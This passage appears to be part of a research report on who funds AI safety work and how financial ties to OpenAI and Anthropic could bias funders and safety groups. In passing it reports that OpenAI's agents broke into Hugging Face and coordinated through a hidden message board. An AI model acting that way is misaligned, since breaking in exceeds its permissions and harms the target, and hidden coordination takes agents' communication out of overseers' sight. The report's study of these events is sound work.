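Donors can fairly claim that they helped to pay for organisations with the staff and knowledge to work on a complicated bill and to try again after a veto. Winning over the public didn't make the difference, since supporters' polls already showed large majorities in favour when the first bill failed. The main change was to the bill itself, along with the backing of a leading AI company and the advice of Newsom's own experts. The companies that fought SB 1047 are at least as responsible for what SB 53 leaves out. Wiener might have written a similar bill without any of the funded groups.

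### Advertisements, accidents and jobs

Pew Research Center has asked Americans since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* gives the results.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Equally concerned and excited | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
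| More excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all the change in public opinion came between 2022 and 2023. FLI published its pause letter in that period, but millions of people also used ChatGPT for the first time, and newspapers began to write about AI constantly. The letter may have influenced how people understood these events, but it can hardly have mattered as much as ChatGPT itself.

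Concern has barely changed since. Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults for the 2026 figure in late June, more than four months after FLI began its advertising campaign. A national poll could easily miss an effect in the five states where the campaign started. Even a rise in concern within those states would be hard to attribute to FLI, because it chose states with Senate elections, where candidates and other groups were also advertising. If FLI had advertised in cities picked at random from a longer list and polled people in every city on the list, it would know much more about what the campaign achieved.

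The effect of the 2026 accidents on public opinion is just as hard to see in these numbers. Pew's June survey came before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and the AP-NORC poll afterwards used a different question. Politics changed more visibly, as data centres became a prominent issue in major races and heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Events like these may make AI a higher priority for people who were already worried, but a question about whether AI is moving too fast would not detect that, because their answer would be the same as before.

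Some public fears about AI can be explained without foundation-funded outreach. Job loss is a leading worry among people concerned about AI (TechSpot, 2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, imagined driverless trucks running day and night on the motorway. When he talked about AI that kills people, he mentioned *Terminator*.

Real harm doesn't automatically lead to strict laws either. After several teenagers' suicides, bereaved parents campaigned for rules on companion chatbots. In October 2025 Newsom signed one bill and vetoed a stricter one. Still, any legislator could understand the parents' case at once. Outreach probably matters most just after such an event, when journalists and politicians want someone to explain what happened and what to do about it. If so, nobody can neatly separate the effect of the campaign from the effect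 of the event, because each would have done less without the other.

### The forecast of 2016

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk would push governments into regulating too early. AI risk has since been publicized, but early regulation has not followed in the United States. By October 2026, heads of AI companies were asking for a slowdown to give regulation time to catch up, but President Trump resisted because he feared it would help China. California's law mainly requires large companies to publish plans and report incidents, which is unlikely to make researchers work in secret or move abroad.

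The European Union fits Karnofsky's concern better, since some companies do find its AI Act burdensome. But the act was first drafted before ChatGPT came out, and warnings about extinction were not the main reason for it. FLI later influenced the act largely by talking to officials, not through the alarm in the press that Karnofsky worried about.

The predicted backlash came when strict regulation was only a prospect. Most experts still reject claims of imminent danger to humanity, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, but the fiercest opposition came from political committees with industry money.

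Caution may still have been right in 2016, but Karnofsky overestimated how quickly public alarm leads to laws. In 2023 about 70% of Americans wanted a regulator for AI, and in 2026 65% said the government had done too little.

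## Are the funders independent of AI companies?

Several donors who fund work on AI risk have also owned part of an AI company, given money to one, or had a senior colleague leave to join one. The new money that AI safety groups expect is tied even more closely to AI companies, because most of it will come from shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. A funder with such ties can still make good grants, but a group that examines these companies is less useful if nobody can tell whether its funding affected what it looked for.

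| Tie | How it could bias a funder | Likely direction |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth made from an AI company | The donor trusts the company that made her rich, or resents it if they fell out | Usually for the company, sometimes against it |
| Shares held now | The donor gains when the company does well or a rival does badly | For the company, against its rivals |
| Staff who move between funder and company | Grantmakers avoid offending a possible employer and trust former colleagues | Mostly for the company, though a new employee may bring the funder's worries with her |
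| Grants to a company | The funder doesn't want to admit that a grant was a mistake | For the company, though the grant may also give the funder influence |

Owning shares in an AI company can also create a bias that looks like concern for safety. Someone who owns part of Anthropic might profit from a strict rule if it hurt OpenAI more than Anthropic. Support for regulation therefore doesn't prove that a donor is independent.

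### A seat on OpenAI's board

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a nonprofit. As part of the arrangement, Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, was to oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week. Open Philanthropy proposed this partnership after OpenAI asked about funding for safety research.

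Open Philanthropy expected more benefit from its partnership with OpenAI than from the work its money would fund. It thought that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky could use his seat on OpenAI's board to press for alignment research and serious analysis of future policy problems.

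The personal ties were unusually close. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties. It also said it had identified OpenAI as one of the two most important AI organisations based largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. It consulted other laboratories and safety groups too, which made the decision less dependent on friends but did not remove the conflict of interest.

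Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI was larger than all of its other AI safety grants combined. He argued that OpenAI mainly gained an endorsement from a respected funder of safety work. The money probably mattered more than he suggested. OpenAI received about $137 million in donations in its first four years, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, so the grant would be more than a fifth of the total if all of it arrived in that period.

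Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021 (Fortune, 2025). Outsiders can't easily tell what he changed, because directors mostly argue in private. Later events suggest that Open Philanthropy may have expected too much from a board seat. The board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but took him back after nearly all of the company's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). The directors had the legal power to remove him but could not run the company without its staff.

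### The donors who own part of Anthropic

The Amodeis and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn invested in its $124 million funding round that year. They therefore had a stake in a leading AI company while paying for much of the research on AI risk.

Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. By one estimate, the stake was worth about $500 million before Anthropic's stock market listing, and it is probably worth much more now. The couple own no shares in OpenAI, since the 2017 grant was a gift.

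The transfer to a nonprofit deals with the most obvious worry, that the funders might protect Anthropic to make themselves richer. But they hope to spend any gains on their causes, which will have more money if Anthropic prospers. They also have not named the nonprofit, so outsiders can't check who decides when to sell.

Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He accepts that this can be fairly criticized, but argues that Anthropic's founders would have raised the money without him and that he can give more when he is richer. He may well be right, which would answer the charge that he sped up AI, but owning Anthropic shares could still affect which groups he supports.

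Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and was still at Open Philanthropy when she helped found the company. He now works at Anthropic, where he led the 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous models. Such a history can matter even if no one acts improperly. His former colleagues at Coefficient Giving may find it harder to judge his work harshly, and younger grantmakers can see that AI companies hire people like them.

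The Omidyar Network, one of Humanity AI's ten partners, bought its stake in Anthropic in 2024 with the stated aim of helping the company keep its ethical commitments. It now has little power to do so by voting. An LLC controlled by Anthropic's seven founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on important matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

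The Omidyar Network also helped petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's plan to become a for-profit company. As an Anthropic shareholder, it stood to gain if its rival OpenAI had trouble raising money. But it has also supported antitrust lawsuits against Google, which owns 13.4% of Anthropic according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. The simplest explanation for both is that the Omidyar Network distrusts powerful technology companies, though critics of the petition were entitled to know about the shares.

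An old tie to an AI company can make a donor hostile to it, as happened with Elon Musk. He gave about $45 million of the $137 million donated to OpenAI, and later started a rival AI company and sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its charitable purpose. He would benefit commercially if a court or regulator held OpenAI back, so his claims need careful checking. They are not necessarily false, though, and regulators in two states thought OpenAI's change of structure serious enough to negotiate its terms.

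### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI, the source of most of its wealth. At the end of 2025 it held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It can't spend most of this without selling shares.

Until recently, the OpenAI Foundation gave away very little. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million the next year, after OpenAI set up its for-profit business. It granted $7.6 million in 2024, including $950,000 for alignment research at Berkeley, and about $41 million in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, called its first big round of grants "an embarrassingly small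 amount of money".

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year. By December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*.

The OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme covers the safety of AI models, protection for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads the programme, and Bret Taylor chairs the boards of both the foundation and the company. Work on vaccines or disease surveillance creates little conflict for them, but a study of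 whether ChatGPT harms teenagers is much more awkward because a bad result could reduce the value of the foundation's shares in OpenAI. The foundation's website describes the programme as support for "practical technical solutions", which seems unlikely to include a campaign to stop companies like OpenAI from building superintelligence.

Some of its other grants leave recipients more freedom. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announces $50 million in unrestricted grants to 163 local nonprofits, which may use any AI product or none. The foundation is therefore not paying them to become OpenAI's customers. But the grants are meant to help them explore uses of AI, and OpenAI would gain if many of them adopted it.

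The foundation's defenders could say that it is more useful than an independent funder because it controls OpenAI and can order the company to delay a dangerous model, which no grant could do. But the foundation would have to accept a large loss on its own holding, and the board's retreat in 2023 shows how much resistance the foundation could expect from staff.

### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

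Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the listing price. In January, Fortune (2026) estimated each founder's wealth at $3.7 billion, which would have made the combined pledge worth about $21 billion.

The founders can change their minds: Anthropic's filing calls their pledges "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent", and each founder sold about $280 million of shares at the listing. According to World Journal's *Anthropic上市 7名創辦人80%股權捐做慈善*, a founder can also give away 98% of these shares and still help direct the 50.1% vote that controls the company. A nonprofit that received the shares would therefore depend on a company that its donor still helped to run.

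Anthropic employees have already been able to sell some shares. A 2025 buyback let longer-serving staff sell up to 20% of their holdings, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. In February 2026 the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in total. Many still can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. About half of employees take part in a scheme in which the company matches the shares they pledge, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

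Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, subject to shareholders' approval. The company will own the fund, which may not pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*. That rule prevents one kind of abuse, but grants from the fund would still be company money. A group that tests Anthropic's models should treat them with the same caution as any other payment from the company.

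### How far one per cent would go

Much of this wealth will probably go to health, poverty and other causes, but a small part would be enough to change AI safety. The expected 2026 figures in Manifund's bulletin add up to about $1.85 billion, with some money counted twice. The table shows what 1% of each holding, spent in one year, would add.

| Holding | Value | 1% of it | Compared with expected AI safety giving in 2026 |
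|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation (end of 2025) | $167bn | $1.67bn | 90% |
| Anthropic founders' pledges (at listing) | $112bn | $1.12bn | 61% |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund (at listing) | $75bn | $0.75bn | 41% |
| All three | $354bn | $3.54bn | 191% |

Half of one per cent of the total would nearly equal all the money the field expected to receive in 2026. The table leaves out pledges by Anthropic's staff, so the real holdings are larger, but their value could fall a long way before anyone sells. Donors also could not sell this many shares quickly without lowering the price.

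The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for examining AI companies will increasingly depend on those companies' share prices. This could bias the groups that examine them even if no donor pressures them. A director who hopes to hire ten people with Anthropic money has reason to worry about a rule that would halve Anthropic's value, even if she thinks the rule is right.

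### Do safety groups go easy on their patrons?

Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a forum user's prediction that donors who work in AI will be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says Coefficient Giving already refuses to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, says it is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

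The refusal to fund PauseAI US fits Elmore's explanation, but Coefficient's staff may simply think that her campaign won't work. People who believe a careful company should build advanced AI may also invest in Anthropic and prefer groups that agree with them, without thinking about the share price. Their grants would look much the same as those of a donor protecting his investment.

Donors with Anthropic shares have paid for work that could cost the company money. Tallinn helps fund Encode through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Encode sponsored the first California safety bill, which Anthropic wanted to change. He also sits on the board of the Future of Life Institute, whose proposed prohibition on superintelligence would stop Anthropic from building its most ambitious systems. Coefficient published George Rosenfeld's letter in favour of slowing AI down. Transformer, which described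 many of Anthropic's ties to its possible donors, gets most of its money from Coefficient.

Coefficient's grantees have examined OpenAI closely too. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist and two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent six days at the company. They reported that the agents had coordinated through a hidden message board. But OpenAI invited them, and Moskovitz and Tuna own none of its shares, so their report is weak evidence of how freely Redwood would criticise Anthropic.

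The record is therefore good evidence against the claim that these funders simply protect the industry, but much weaker evidence that they would support a damaging investigation of Anthropic alone. Most of the examples concern OpenAI or rules for every large developer, and Anthropic might find such rules easier to meet than its rivals would. A harder test would come if a group that expects donations from Anthropic's staff had to decide whether to say publicly that a new Claude model is too dangerous to release.

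Anthropic's policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company, but Karnofsky has noted that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best able to do the reviews. If staff give generously to every competent group, Anthropic may have trouble finding a reviewer that meets its own standard.

### Which safeguards would help

Recusal means a person with a conflict of interest leaves the decision to someone else. This works well when a grantmaker is married to an employee of an AI company, because a colleague can handle the grant, but badly when the main donor has the conflict, because that colleague works for the donor.

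Disclosure takes little effort and lets readers judge for themselves, as Open Philanthropy's account of the 2017 grant did. But it does not remove the conflict of interest, and people can forget to disclose something. Transformer published its article on Anthropic's money with several disclosures about its own funders and later had to add one about Longview Philanthropy.

Selling the shares removes the financial interest completely, but it can be expensive. Anthropic was worth $61.5 billion at the time of the 2025 buyback and about 24 times as much at the listing. New investment explains part of the increase, but a donor who sold in 2025 would still have had much less to give to charity. Moving shares to a nonprofit, as Moskovitz and Tuna did, keeps the money but also some of the conflict. They could improve this arrangement by naming the nonprofit and publishing a fixed timetable for selling,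 so that nobody could hold on to the shares in the hope of a more favorable law.

A pooled fund can separate the donor from the recipient. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the British government's AI Security Institute. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* says OpenAI has no influence over which projects receive money. A researcher who wins a grant owes OpenAI nothing and may not know whether its money paid for her work. But OpenAI supplied more than a fifth of the total, so the fund's managers might hesitate to upset the company if they wanted another contribution.

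Recipients can also refuse money. METR takes none from AI companies, their executives or people it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and it has turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism refuses money from leading AI companies and currently from their employees. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while the Center for AI Safety and FAR.AI have no published policy on gifts from their employees, according to Transformer. Policies on companies and employees may not cover investors. Tarbell, for example, accepts grants from Coefficient, whose main donors put Anthropic shares into a nonprofit they have not named.

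Having several funders makes a group more independent only if their money comes from different sources. Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have separate staff and procedures, but investors in Anthropic pay for both. A group with grants from these two would be less independent than one with grants from Coefficient and the Sloan Foundation. A university team that studies the mathematics of alignment probably only needs to disclose its funders. A group that decides whether a company's model is safe should refuse money from that company and its staff, and should be able to lose any single funder without closing.

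### What would show bias

A foundation's list of grants can't show bias, because it leaves out rejected proposals. Coefficient could let an outside researcher see those proposals in confidence. Experts who didn't know the decisions could score each proposal's quality and judge how much the work might harm Anthropic or OpenAI. If Coefficient rejected good proposals that threatened Anthropic more often than equally good ones that threatened OpenAI, the Anthropic shares would be a likely explanation. If it rejected both kinds equally often, a general dislike of confrontation would be more likely.

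Bias among recipients would appear in what they publish. Two groups, one funded by Anthropic's staff and one not, could test the same Claude model and the same OpenAI model with the same methods. If the first group was milder than the second about Claude but not about the OpenAI model, readers would have good reason to distrust it. A single result like this could be due to chance, so the groups would have to repeat the comparison over many models.

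Many of Anthropic's employees can't give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so researchers still have time to record how often each safety group criticises Anthropic before the largest donations arrive. They could then check whether the groups that receive the most money start to criticise Anthropic less while criticising OpenAI and Google as much as before.
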